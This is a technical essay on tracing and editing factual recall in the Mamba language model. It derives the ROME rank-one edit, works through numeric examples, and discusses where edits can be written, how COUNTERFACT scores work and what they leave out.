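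The fall therefore shows that the path does something useful with the current token's state, but it cannot show that the path fetches anything about Jordan from earlier tokens. Evidence for fetching has to come from experiments in which the earlier tokens differ. Restoring $s$ is one such experiment, because the saved values include what the clean run's recurrence carried over from "Jordan". That patch has a strong effect at the late site.

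Finally, the experiment freezes a path in all later layers at once, so it does not identify which block matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, a finer method in which a patch affects only one chosen target component. It can distinguish a component that passes information on from one that only amplifies a signal travelling by another route. This would be useful for studying the gate, which might carry facts about the subject or only select which channels get through.

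### Subtracting the effects of the two paths

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude from the severing results that $W_o$ has an even larger role than either $W_g$ or the Conv+SSM path. In an appendix, they try to isolate its contribution by subtraction:

$$R = \mathrm{IE}_o - (\mathrm{IE}_s + \mathrm{IE}_g)$$

The remainder $R$ is close to zero at the late site but stays high at the early site, more visibly than the effect of $g$ alone does. The paper takes this as confirmation that $W_o$ mediates recall at the early site.

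The appendix does not expand the product of $s$ and $g$, but the block's equation is enough to show what the remainder contains. For one block and one token, write the clean values as the corrupted values plus a change: $s = s^* + \delta_s$ and $g = g^* + \delta_g$. Then

$$o - o^* = W_o\big(s \otimes g - s^* \otimes g^*\big) = \underbrace{W_o(\delta_s \otimes g^*)}_{S} + \underbrace{W_o(s^* \otimes \delta_g)}_{G} + \underbrace{W_o(\delta_s \otimes \delta_g)}_{I}$$

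Restoring $s$ alone adds $S$ to the residual state, and restoring $g$ alone adds $G$. Restoring $o$ adds both, plus the term $I$, which exists only when $s$ and $g$ change together. In the example channel, $s$ and $g$ each change by 1.9, so $S$, $G$ and $I$ are 0.19, 0.19 and 3.61, and $I$ accounts for 90% of the total.

$W_o$ appears in all three terms and is the same matrix in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, so the subtraction cannot isolate its effect. We can check this by restoring the whole product $s \otimes g$, the input to $W_o$. Since $o = W_o(s \otimes g)$, restoring the product has exactly the same effect as restoring $o$, and the difference between the two IEs is zero at every layer and token.

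The remainder also depends on what happens after the block. Let $F(u)$ be the probability of the right answer when the block adds a change $u$ to the corrupted state. Then

$$R = \frac{F(S+G+I) - F(S) - F(G) + F(0)}{p(o) - p^*(o)}$$

If $F$ were linear, only the effect of $I$ would remain. But $F$ is nonlinear, because later blocks multiply and normalise and the model converts its final scores into probabilities. The separate effects of $S$ and $G$ therefore need not add up to their joint effect, even when $I = 0$. Restoring ten layers at a time, as in the patching maps, adds interactions between layers.

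This four-term pattern (both, minus each one alone, plus neither) is well known in epidemiology, where *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula of the same form for what it calls mediated interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse it for activation patching in transformers and prove that the interaction between a component and the routes around it is zero when the rest of the model is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range. This result relies on transformer components adding their outputs to the residual state. In a Mamba block, $s$ and $g$ multiply first, so $I$ can be nonzero even if everything downstream is affine.

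Interactions of this kind can be as large as the separate effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on predicting which of two names should receive an object, and replaced the outputs of attention heads with values from another prompt. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in a known circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits. Replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other heads raise the preference when the circuit is intact and lower it when it is not. The researchers treat such interactions as information about how components cooperate, and the remainder in Mamba is useful in the same way. A high remainder at the last subject token suggests that recall there needs $s$ and $g$ to change together.

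The late site supports this reading. The remainder does not survive there, even though the late blocks also write to the residual state through their own $W_o$ matrices and $o$ was again the strongest mediator in the severing experiment. If the remainder measured a contribution from $W_o$, it should have survived. An interaction explains why it did not. Both prompts end with the same word, and restoring $g$ there has very little effect. If $g$ barely changes in the channels that matter, $G$ and $I$ are both small, and restoring $s$ has almost the same effect as restoring $o$.

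Attribution methods that divide a prediction among a model's parts face the same difficulty. *MambaLRP* (2024) shows that standard gradient propagation credits each of the two factors in Mamba's product with the product's full value, making the total twice as large as it should be. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses explicit rules to allocate interactions among pathways in a Mamba-based vision model. A product has no natural split between its factors, so any percentage for $s$ or $g$ depends partly on the rule the researcher chose.

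### Which claims about the three matrices hold

This evidence does not show that $W_o$ is a stronger mediator than $W_g$. Severing $o$ freezes everything the block does to that token, including the effects of $W_a$, $W_g$, the convolution and the recurrence, so we would expect it to hurt most even if $W_o$ stored nothing about Jordan. At the last subject token, blocks up to about layer 28 do write information that the answer depends on, and this information passes through $W_o$. Patching cannot determine whether the information is already present in the product $s \otimes g$ or whether $W_o$ turns that product into "basketball".

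The evidence for $W_g$ is more direct. Its path contains one learned matrix and a fixed function, so freezing $g$ cuts off only the response of $W_g$ within the block. The large loss shows that recall at the subject token depends on that response. It does not show that the gate could supply the fact without a matching $s$. Few other methods test the gate. Endy and colleagues note that their method, which blocks information between tokens, cannot explain operations such as gating.

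Severing reveals less about $W_a$ than about the other matrices. The $s$ path also contains the convolution and the recurrence, which have their own weights, so a loss from freezing $s$ could come from any of the three. Freezing $s$ also does not change the information that flows from the token to later words, and all of that information passes through $W_a$. The ranking of $s$ below $g$ is therefore weak evidence about how much $W_a$ matters.

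These results all fit the broader conclusion of Sen Sharma and colleagues that Mamba does not separate recall between groups of parameters as cleanly as a transformer does. Testing whether one of the matrices can hold a fact requires changing the matrix itself.

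## How a rank-one edit is computed and where it can be written in Mamba

To test whether a matrix can store a fact, Sen Sharma and colleagues edited it with ROME, which adds a correction $D$ to one weight matrix $W$ to change the output for one input and barely change the outputs for other inputs. The derivation requires only that $W$ multiplies a vector, so it applies to $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ as well as to a transformer's $W_{down}$. But these three Mamba matrices receive different inputs, and the block uses their outputs differently.

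### Deriving the correction

Suppose $W$ stores pairs of a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, so that $Wk_j \approx v_j$. The keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$. In deriving ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The editor wants to add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, where $k_*$ stands for Michael Jordan and $v_*$ leads the model to answer "soccer". The new matrix $\hat W = W + D$ should return $v_*$ exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as it can:

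$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Because $W$ was the best fit, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\|\hat W K - V\|^2 = \|WK - V\|^2 + \|DK\|^2$$

The editor cannot change the first part. The second is the total squared change in the outputs for the old keys, so the editor never needs to know the old values. To minimise it under the constraint, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, with one entry per output, and set the derivative to zero. With $C = KK^T$, this gives

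$$DC = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint requires $Dk_* = v_* - Wk_*$, which fixes $\Lambda$:

$$D = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, meaning the covariance computed without subtracting the mean. It is unrelated to the readout $C_i$ in Mamba's recurrence. $C$ describes which directions the old keys usually take. Its overall scale cancels in the formula, so an average over a sample of text works as well as a sum over all keys.

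$D$ is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. The effect on any key $k$ is easier to see in this form:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $\alpha(k)$ is the share of the edit that the key $k$ receives, and it equals 1 for $k_*$. The edit shifts the output for any other key in the same direction as the output for $k_*$, or in exactly the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on that key's overlap with $k_*$.

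### A two-dimensional example

Take keys and values with two entries each, and read the two outputs as scores for "basketball" and "soccer". Let

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Before the edit, Jordan's key gives $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, so "basketball" wins. The output has to change by $(-2, 3)$. Inverting $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (4/3, -2/3)$, and the denominator is $4/3$. Therefore

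$$D = \begin{bmatrix} -2 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 3 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Key | Share of the edit, $\alpha$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Jordan | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | (1.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 2.1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) |

The key (0.5, 1) keeps its output even though it is not orthogonal to Jordan's key. Without the covariance, the simplest correction would be $(v_* - Wk_*)k_*^T$, which would give this key half the change. ROME instead tilts the row of $D$ away from directions that old keys often take. This lowers the squared disturbance, averaged over the keys that $C$ describes, from 13 to 9.75.

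The key (0.8, 0.6) shows how an edit loses specificity. If it belongs to another basketball player, it receives half of Jordan's change, which is enough to make that player's answer "soccer" too. A fifth would have made the two scores equal. In the last row, the key (0, 1) is at right angles to Jordan's, but the tilt gives it a negative share of the change, so its answer moves from "soccer" to "basketball".

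COUNTERFACT tests each edit on related subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, these might be the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because their representations lie close to that of the edited subject, where a linear edit is most likely to have unintended effects.

The covariance protects these neighbours only weakly. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, taken at every token in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, so the Louvre contributes to $C$ only as often as it appears in that sample.

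MEMIT, the method for editing many facts at once from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaces the exact constraint with a compromise. *O-Edit* (2024) gives its update for a single fact as

$$D = (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^T\,(\lambda C + k_*k_*^T)^{-1}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on old associations, and suggests that ROME's strict constraint may disrupt more of what the model knows. For one fact with the same key and value, however, the formula reduces to ROME's $D$ multiplied by $q/(\lambda + q)$, with $q = k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$. In the example, $q = 4/3$, so $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the whole edit to 57%. Jordan's output becomes (0.86, 1.71) and the other player's becomes (1.03, 1.46), so both still switch to "soccer". The compromise weakens the edit and the spillover in equal proportion.

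AlphaEdit, one of ten methods that *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compares, instead projects the change onto directions that the preserved knowledge does not use. This works only if such directions exist. In the example, the old keys span both dimensions, so a strict projection would remove the entire edit.

### Choosing the key and the value

The vector that represents Jordan depends on the text before the name. Meng and colleagues therefore put short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the keys at the last subject token to get $k_*$. Their appendix lists 20 such texts, ten of five tokens and ten of ten. The overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 when they used the subject without a prefix, while longer or more numerous prefixes made almost no difference. Since $\alpha$ is linear in the key, its average over these contexts is exactly 1, though the edit may be somewhat weaker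 or stronger in any single context.

The key does not depend on the relation, because a left-to-right model processes "Jordan" before "professionally played". Its state at "Jordan" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his sport or his birthplace, so the edited matrix makes the same change in both cases. The value $v_*$ therefore has to change the model's answer about his sport without changing its other answers about him.

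To find such a value, Meng and colleagues kept the weights fixed, replaced the matrix's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusted $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p)\Big] + 100 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is a random prefix, $p$ is the prompt that states the fact, and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term rewards the new answer. The second penalises any change, measured by KL divergence, in what the model predicts after a neutral prompt $p'$, such as "Michael Jordan is a". The search takes at most 20 steps, and a complete edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card.

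Sen Sharma and colleagues describe this search as the step that keeps other subjects intact, so that after an edit to Emmanuel Macron, the model still outputs that Joe Biden is president of the United States. But the penalty in the formula applies only to the edited subject. $C$ and the difference between the two subjects' keys protect the fact about Biden.

The penalty is also narrow, since a single prompt cannot draw out everything the model knows about a subject. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described it as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edited model had partly lost the fact that *Sonic Drift 2* was a game.

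### When the code uses two different keys

The formula uses one key throughout, but the original ROME code did not. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$D_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

If the two keys are similar, this hardly matters. If they are not, the denominator can come close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, let the bare key be (0.55, 1) and leave everything else as it was. The denominator drops from 1.33 to 0.067, and the correction becomes

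$$D_{code} = \begin{bmatrix} -22 & 11 \\ 40 & -20 \end{bmatrix}$$

The output for the bare key is still exactly (0, 3), so the edit looks successful on its own prompt, but the other player's output jumps to (−9.4, 20.6).

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed this in GPT-2 XL. Their paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared ordinary edits with edits that ruined the model. The denominator averaged 9.60 for the ordinary edits and 0.04 for the harmful ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity, which increases as its predictions of ordinary text get worse, from 69 to about 26,000. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful cases had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, where the token has no earlier text to draw on and its key is unlike other keys. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces the failure by editing "China is located on the continent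 of" to give "Antarctica", which raises perplexity fiftyfold.

Using the averaged key everywhere stops the collapse. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured an overall score of 80.2 with the corrected code and 57.5 with the original. The correction alone does not make the difficult edits work. When Yang and colleagues tested those cases in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new fact only 5% of the time, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Putting random text in front of the test prompts raised the rate to 100%.

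A Mamba model also has no earlier text at the first token, since its recurrent state is empty and its convolution has no previous tokens to use. Any version of ROME for Mamba that copies the original code could therefore fail in the same way. Llama 2 avoids this failure because its tokenizer adds a special token before every prompt, but it too collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed that token.

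### Keys and values in a Mamba block

In a transformer, ROME reads the key just before $W_{down}$. Mamba has three places where the key can be read. The sizes below are for Mamba-2.8b, and the memory figures assume 32-bit numbers.

| | $W_a$ | $W_g$ | $W_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | normalised residual state | normalised residual state | $s \otimes g$ |
| Entries in the key | 2,560 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
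| Output that $v_*$ replaces | $a$, the input to the convolution | the gate before its SiLU | $o$, the block's output |
| Entries in the value | 5,120 | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| Size of $C$ | 2,560 × 2,560, about 26 MB | the same $C$ as for $W_a$ | 5,120 × 5,120, about 105 MB |

$W_a$ and $W_g$ receive the same vector, so they share one covariance $C$ per layer. Their key is the residual state after the normalisation that the Hugging Face Mamba code (2024) applies before the block. This step divides the state by its root mean square and rescales each entry by a learned weight. Across all 64 layers, the covariances take about 1.7 GB for the input projections and 6.7 GB for $W_o$.

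The normalisation also affects specificity, because it removes most differences in length between keys. The share $\alpha$ that a subject receives therefore depends mainly on the direction of its residual state. The code does not normalise $s \otimes g$, so a key for $W_o$ that points the same way as Jordan's but is twice as long receives twice the change. Mamba-2 would differ because it normalises just before the output projection.

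The keys also contain different amounts of context. In the first block, the residual state at "Jordan" is the embedding of that token, which is the same for Michael Jordan, the economist with that surname and the country. An edit to $W_a$ or $W_g$ in that block would apply to all three at full strength. The key for $W_o$ in the same block already includes information from "Michael", because the convolution has combined the two tokens. In higher blocks, the residual state already contains context gathered by lower blocks, so the keys differ only in the context that the current block adds.

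That extra context could also make the $W_o$ key less stable, since the recurrence carries the random prefixes into $s$ along with the first name. Having 5,120 dimensions instead of 2,560 leaves more room to keep subjects apart, but the extra dimensions help only if the subjects' keys differ along them.

### Two halves of one stored matrix

$W_a$ and $W_g$ are separate matrices in the equations, but Hugging Face's code stores them as one, `in_proj`, and splits its output into two equal parts. The first goes to the convolution and the second becomes the gate. vLLM, a program for running language models, does the same in its *mamba_mixer*. The official package also follows this layout. Skeptric's *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference* prints the structure of a smaller model, in which a single projection takes 768 entries to 3,072 and feeds a convolution with 1,536 channels.

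In Mamba-2.8b, `in_proj` has shape 10,240 × 2,560, with $W_a$ in the first 5,120 rows and $W_g$ in the rest. Changing only one of them means writing to only its half of the rows. The least-squares problem separates by row, so solving it for half the matrix gives the same rows as solving it for the whole.

Sen Sharma and colleagues edited the three projections separately, but the layout also allows a single edit to the full `in_proj`. This edit would still have rank one, with one row vector $C^{-1}k_*$ and a column of 10,240 entries, and it would change $a$ and the gate together. The earlier patching and severing results suggest that recall at the subject token depends on $s$ and $g$ changing together, so a joint edit might need smaller changes than an edit to either half alone.

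### How each edit reaches the answer

An edit to $W_o$ changes the residual state most directly, by adding $\alpha(k)(v_* - Wk_*)$ to the block's output at "Jordan". The blocks above read the changed state and carry it to "played" through their own Conv+SSM paths. The edited block does not itself carry the change to later words, so a change to the last block's output at "Jordan" would never reach the end of the prompt.

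An edit to $W_g$ also changes the output only at its own token, by rescaling what the Conv+SSM path supplies there:

$$\Delta o = W_o\big(s \otimes (g_{new} - g_{old})\big)$$

A channel in which $s$ is zero stays at zero whatever the gate value. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so an edit can amplify a channel or switch it off but can hardly reverse its sign. The search for $v_*$ must find 5,120 gate values that turn the existing $s$ into an output that leads to "soccer". Another player with the same share $\alpha$ has a different $s$, so the same change to the gate may produce a different output for that player.

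With SiLU, a neighbour's output also no longer changes in proportion to the share of the edit it receives, unlike in the two-dimensional example. Suppose the edit moves one gate channel from −4 to 4 before SiLU, which takes its output from −0.07 to 3.93. A neighbour that starts at −4 and receives half the change ends at 0, where its gate output is 0, so it makes less than 2% of the full output change. If the edit goes from 4 to −4 instead, a neighbour that starts at 4 and receives half the change makes 98% of the full output change. Spillover through the gate can be much smaller or much larger than an estimate based on $\alpha$.

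An edit to $W_a$ has the longest route, and the only one that reaches later tokens inside the edited block. Through the convolution, the new $a$ at "Jordan" affects $c$ at "Jordan" and at the next three tokens. After SiLU, the changed $c$ does several things at once:

- It enters the recurrent state, and so reaches later tokens.
- It changes the step size $\Delta_i$ and the other quantities that depend on the token, and so also how much the block remembers of "Michael".
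- It changes $s$ directly. Hugging Face's code adds a learned multiple of $c$ to the recurrence's output in each channel, a term that the block's equations in the Mamba study leave out.

When the changed information arrives at "played", the gate at that token scales it before $W_o$ writes it out. The outcome therefore depends on both the name and the words after it.

The edit could fail on paraphrases because the search for $v_*$ adds random text only before the subject and keeps the words after it fixed. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", the last word is close enough to "Jordan" for the convolution to carry the change there directly. A value that relied on this shortcut would work on the edit prompt but fail on a paraphrase with six words between the name and the answer, where only the recurrence can carry the change.

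For all three matrices, the search for $v_*$ replaces the output only at the last subject token, whereas the edited matrix acts on every token of every prompt. Later tokens such as "professionally" and "played" may have keys that overlap with $k_*$ because they contain information about Jordan. For $W_o$, the overlap can arise within the edited block, since the recurrence brings Jordan's information into $s$ at those tokens. The edit could then push towards "soccer" a second time at "played", where the model makes its prediction, and the search does not account for this.

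## Editing results by layer and projection, and what the scores leave out

Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to edit $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ separately, layer by layer, in Mamba-2.8b, and $W_{down}$ in Pythia-2.8b. At each site they made the edits from the first 2,000 records of COUNTERFACT. The scoring rules are more lenient than they sound, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

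### How the scores work

Take the edit that turns Michael Jordan into a soccer player, so that $o$ is "basketball" and $o^*$ is "soccer".

| Score | Prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (ES) | "Michael Jordan professionally played" | $p(o^*) > p(o)$ |
| Generalization (PS) | paraphrases of that prompt | $p(o^*) > p(o)$ |
| Specificity (NS) | the same question about similar subjects | $p(o) > p(o^*)$ |

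Here the similar subjects are other basketball players. Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/\mathrm{ES} + 1/\mathrm{PS} + 1/\mathrm{NS}}$$

Suppose an edit site has an efficacy of 98, a generalization of 60 and a specificity of 75. Then $S = 3/(0.0102 + 0.0167 + 0.0133) = 74.6$, a little below the ordinary average of 77.7. If generalization falls to 20, the ordinary average is 64.3 but $S$ drops to 40.8, so a site needs good scores on all three measures to get a high $S$.

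$S$ is nonzero for both unedited and ruined models, and GPT-J has been scored in both states. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, scored it before editing and after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, scored it after 20,877 sequential edits with MEMIT. The values of $S$ below are calculated from their three scores.

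| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.7 | 18.1 | 83.4 | 22.9 |
| After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 | 89.2 |
| After 20,877 MEMIT edits | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 49.8 |

The unedited model already gives the false object a higher probability than the true one in 15.7% of the records, and it gets about a sixth of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Editing therefore lowers specificity by about 8 points, to 75.7, which is 24 points below a perfect score.

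The last row shows the scores of a model that no longer responds to the prompt. Because it gives the same probabilities for every prompt, it prefers either "soccer" everywhere or "basketball" everywhere for each record. Preferring "soccer" passes efficacy and generalization and fails specificity, and preferring "basketball" does the reverse. Efficacy and generalization are therefore equal, specificity is 100 minus efficacy, and all three are near 50. Such a model has more than twice the $S$ of an unedited one. The original ROME code scored 57.5 after 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, which is not far above the score of a model that ignores its prompt.

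### The sweep

The sweep of Mamba-2.8b found high scores across a range of early and middle layers for any one of the three matrices. Edits to $W_o$ did best. They generalized better than edits to the other two, had competitive specificity, and reached the highest overall score. Each matrix also had its own weak region:

- Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in the early layers, where edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ generalized well. (Sen Sharma and colleagues' project page gives specificity as the early weakness of $W_a$, but the paper gives generalization.)
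- Edits to $W_g$ suddenly lost efficacy and generalization at some middle layers.
- For both $W_g$ and $W_o$, generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43.

In Pythia-2.8b, edits to $W_{down}$ also worked well at a range of layers, and Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the results for Mamba's $W_o$ as similar. The comparison is fairly loose because Pythia has one candidate matrix in each of 32 layers, while Mamba has three in each of 64, so the best of 32 sites is compared with the best of 192. Chance has little effect on the comparison, though, because with 2,000 edits per site, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 0.7 points.

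By the same arithmetic, the drops in $W_g$ are too sudden to be noise. The cause is more likely on the output side, where the edit can only rescale what the Conv+SSM path supplies. At some layers, the search for $v_*$ may find no gate values that make "soccer" more probable than "basketball". The loss at the end of that search would show whether this happens. An unusual key could also cause erratic results, as it did in GPT-2 XL when the original ROME code mixed two keys. But $W_a$ and $W_g$ read the same vector and share one covariance matrix, so a bad key at some layer should spoil both, and the drops appear in $W_g$.

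Edits to $W_a$ may do poorly in early layers because they rely on the convolution's short reach and so fail on longer paraphrases. But every layer has the same convolution, so this does not explain why the weakness appears only in early layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead connect the weakness to the severing experiment, in which freezing $s$ at the last subject token did less damage than freezing $g$ or $o$.

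The fall after layer 43 occurs because Mamba's answer stops depending on the state at "Jordan" around layer 46, so an edit made there in a much later layer comes too late to reach the end of the prompt. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique of ROME on the forum LessWrong, notes the same pattern in GPT-2, where edits generalize in the early layers but not in the late ones.

### Did the tracing results predict the best site?

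Sen Sharma and colleagues read the sweep as largely consistent with their patching and severing results. The results do agree in places, but the maps support more than one prediction, which makes agreement too easy to find. The effect of the gate output $g$ is concentrated at the last subject token, like that of a transformer's MLP, which suggests editing $W_g$. The block output $o$ has the largest effect at that token, which suggests editing $W_o$. Since $W_o$ gave the best results, the paper cites the size of the effect of $o$. If $W_g$ had done best, the paper could have cited the concentration of $g$ as equally good support.

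Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing directly in transformers. They edited each of the 652 facts that they had traced in GPT-J with ROME at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They did not use the pass-or-fail efficacy score. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible gain in probability the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - p_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

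For each fact and layer, they also computed a tracing effect by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and taking the largest effect over the prompt's tokens. If facts are easiest to rewrite where tracing finds them, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

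That figure is so high partly because there was little variance to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except 28, the last. Much of the variance is therefore probably the gap between layer 28 and the rest, and tracing could hardly add anything where nearly every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues got the same result in settings where tracing had more room to help. They repeated the test with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with fine-tuning in place of ROME, and with edits that erase or amplify a fact. Across their editing methods and problems, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

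That largest gain came from making editing as much like tracing as possible, by adding noise to the subject and forcing the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

They hypothesize that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information accumulates in the residual state over many layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because a model usually breaks if its layers are reordered. They still credit tracing with one useful result for editing, which is that the last subject token is important. ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens.

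The Mamba sweep offers some support for overriding. Severing showed that the state at "Jordan" is mostly complete by about layer 28, but edits to $W_o$ keep working until about layer 43. For some 15 layers, then, an edit can still replace a fact that is already in place. Success in those layers seems to depend on whether later blocks have yet to read the state, not on whether the edited block recalls the fact. And since the same facts can be edited into $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ at many layers, a successful edit doesn't show which of them stored the facts.

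The sweep compares averages with averages, so unlike the transformer study, it cannot settle whether tracing predicts where edits work best. Meng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in GPT-2 XL, and Hase and colleagues found that it hid the lack of any relationship at the level of individual facts. The equivalent test for Mamba would trace each of the 2,000 facts separately, edit it at each layer and matrix, and check whether the trace predicts which edits work best for that fact. Mamba's scores vary more between sites than ROME's do in GPT-J, so this would be a fairer test of tracing than the original.

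### What counts as success

An edit passes the efficacy test when "soccer" becomes more likely than "basketball". In an invented example, the probability of "soccer" rises from 0.001 to 0.03, "basketball" falls to 0.02, and "golf" rises to 0.40. The edit counts as a full success, even though the model's most likely answer is now "golf". The rewrite score of Hase and colleagues would be 0.03. The published scores for Mamba do not distinguish this model from one that gives "soccer" a high probability.

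COUNTERFACT also has prompts for longer text, which test whether the edited model writes fluently and consistently with the new fact. The overall score $S$ leaves out these tests, although they can reveal problems that the probability scores miss. When Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's results after 2,000 edits, the three probability scores closely matched the published values, but the edited models generated incoherent text. Part of the cause was a function in the released code that seems to misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models' text scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the edits or a remaining bug caused this.

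Paraphrases are also a mild test of generalization, because they keep the subject's name and change only the words around it. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls for stricter tests and cites an earlier one, portability, which checks whether a model draws the consequences of an edit. After an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's university education from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods score about 90% on paraphrases and about 50% on portability.

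Niu and colleagues added two tests, symmetry and synonymy, on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. In the symmetry test, after an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". In the synonymy test, after an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME produced the new answer to the edit prompt in 96% to 100% of cases, but it scored much lower on symmetry and synonymy. ROME could also change grammar. When Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to write "is" after "the authors near the taxi drivers", it did so for authors but not for pilots. They conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of which words follow which, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

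*But is it really in Rome?* gives more examples of this sort, mostly from GPT-2. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does so when the prompt names the tower, but it may still place the tower in Paris when the prompt is about Paris. After an edit made cheese come from something other than milk, "fromage" kept its old association, while "cheddar" and some other cheeses changed. Edits can also affect unrelated sentences. After an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, a model given a prompt that mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama is from answered "Rome".

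Some of these failures follow from ROME's design and are not really evidence about how the model stores facts. ROME attaches its correction to the key for one subject at one token. A prompt that starts with "Ottawa" never produces the key for "Canada" at the point where it is needed, so the correction does not apply. The model may also have stored the two directions separately from the start, in which case a symmetry test requires one edit to change two facts. It is also unclear what a complete edit would include. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves open which tower now stands in Paris.

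The synonym failures are harder to excuse, because treating a toothache and tooth pain alike requires no new decision. A rank-one edit spreads by the similarity of keys, so in the cheese example it reached "cheddar", a different thing, and missed "fromage", the French word for cheese. No choice of $v_*$ can fix this, since the share $\alpha$ that each word receives depends only on the keys.

The mathematics gives no reason to expect Mamba to do better on reversed prompts or synonyms, since an edit to any of its three matrices is also tied to the subject's key. Mamba might do worse on spillover into later sentences. The key for $W_o$ includes whatever the recurrence has carried forward from earlier tokens, so after a mention of the Louvre, the key at "Obama" could overlap with the edited key inside the edited block itself.

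### Thousands of edits

The Mamba sweep edited facts one at a time, and ROME's standard test procedure restores the original weights before each new edit. Someone correcting a model over months would leave the edits in place. *But is it really in Rome?* found that ROME could make about ten edits before performance degraded. Mismatched keys in the original ROME code caused some of that degradation.

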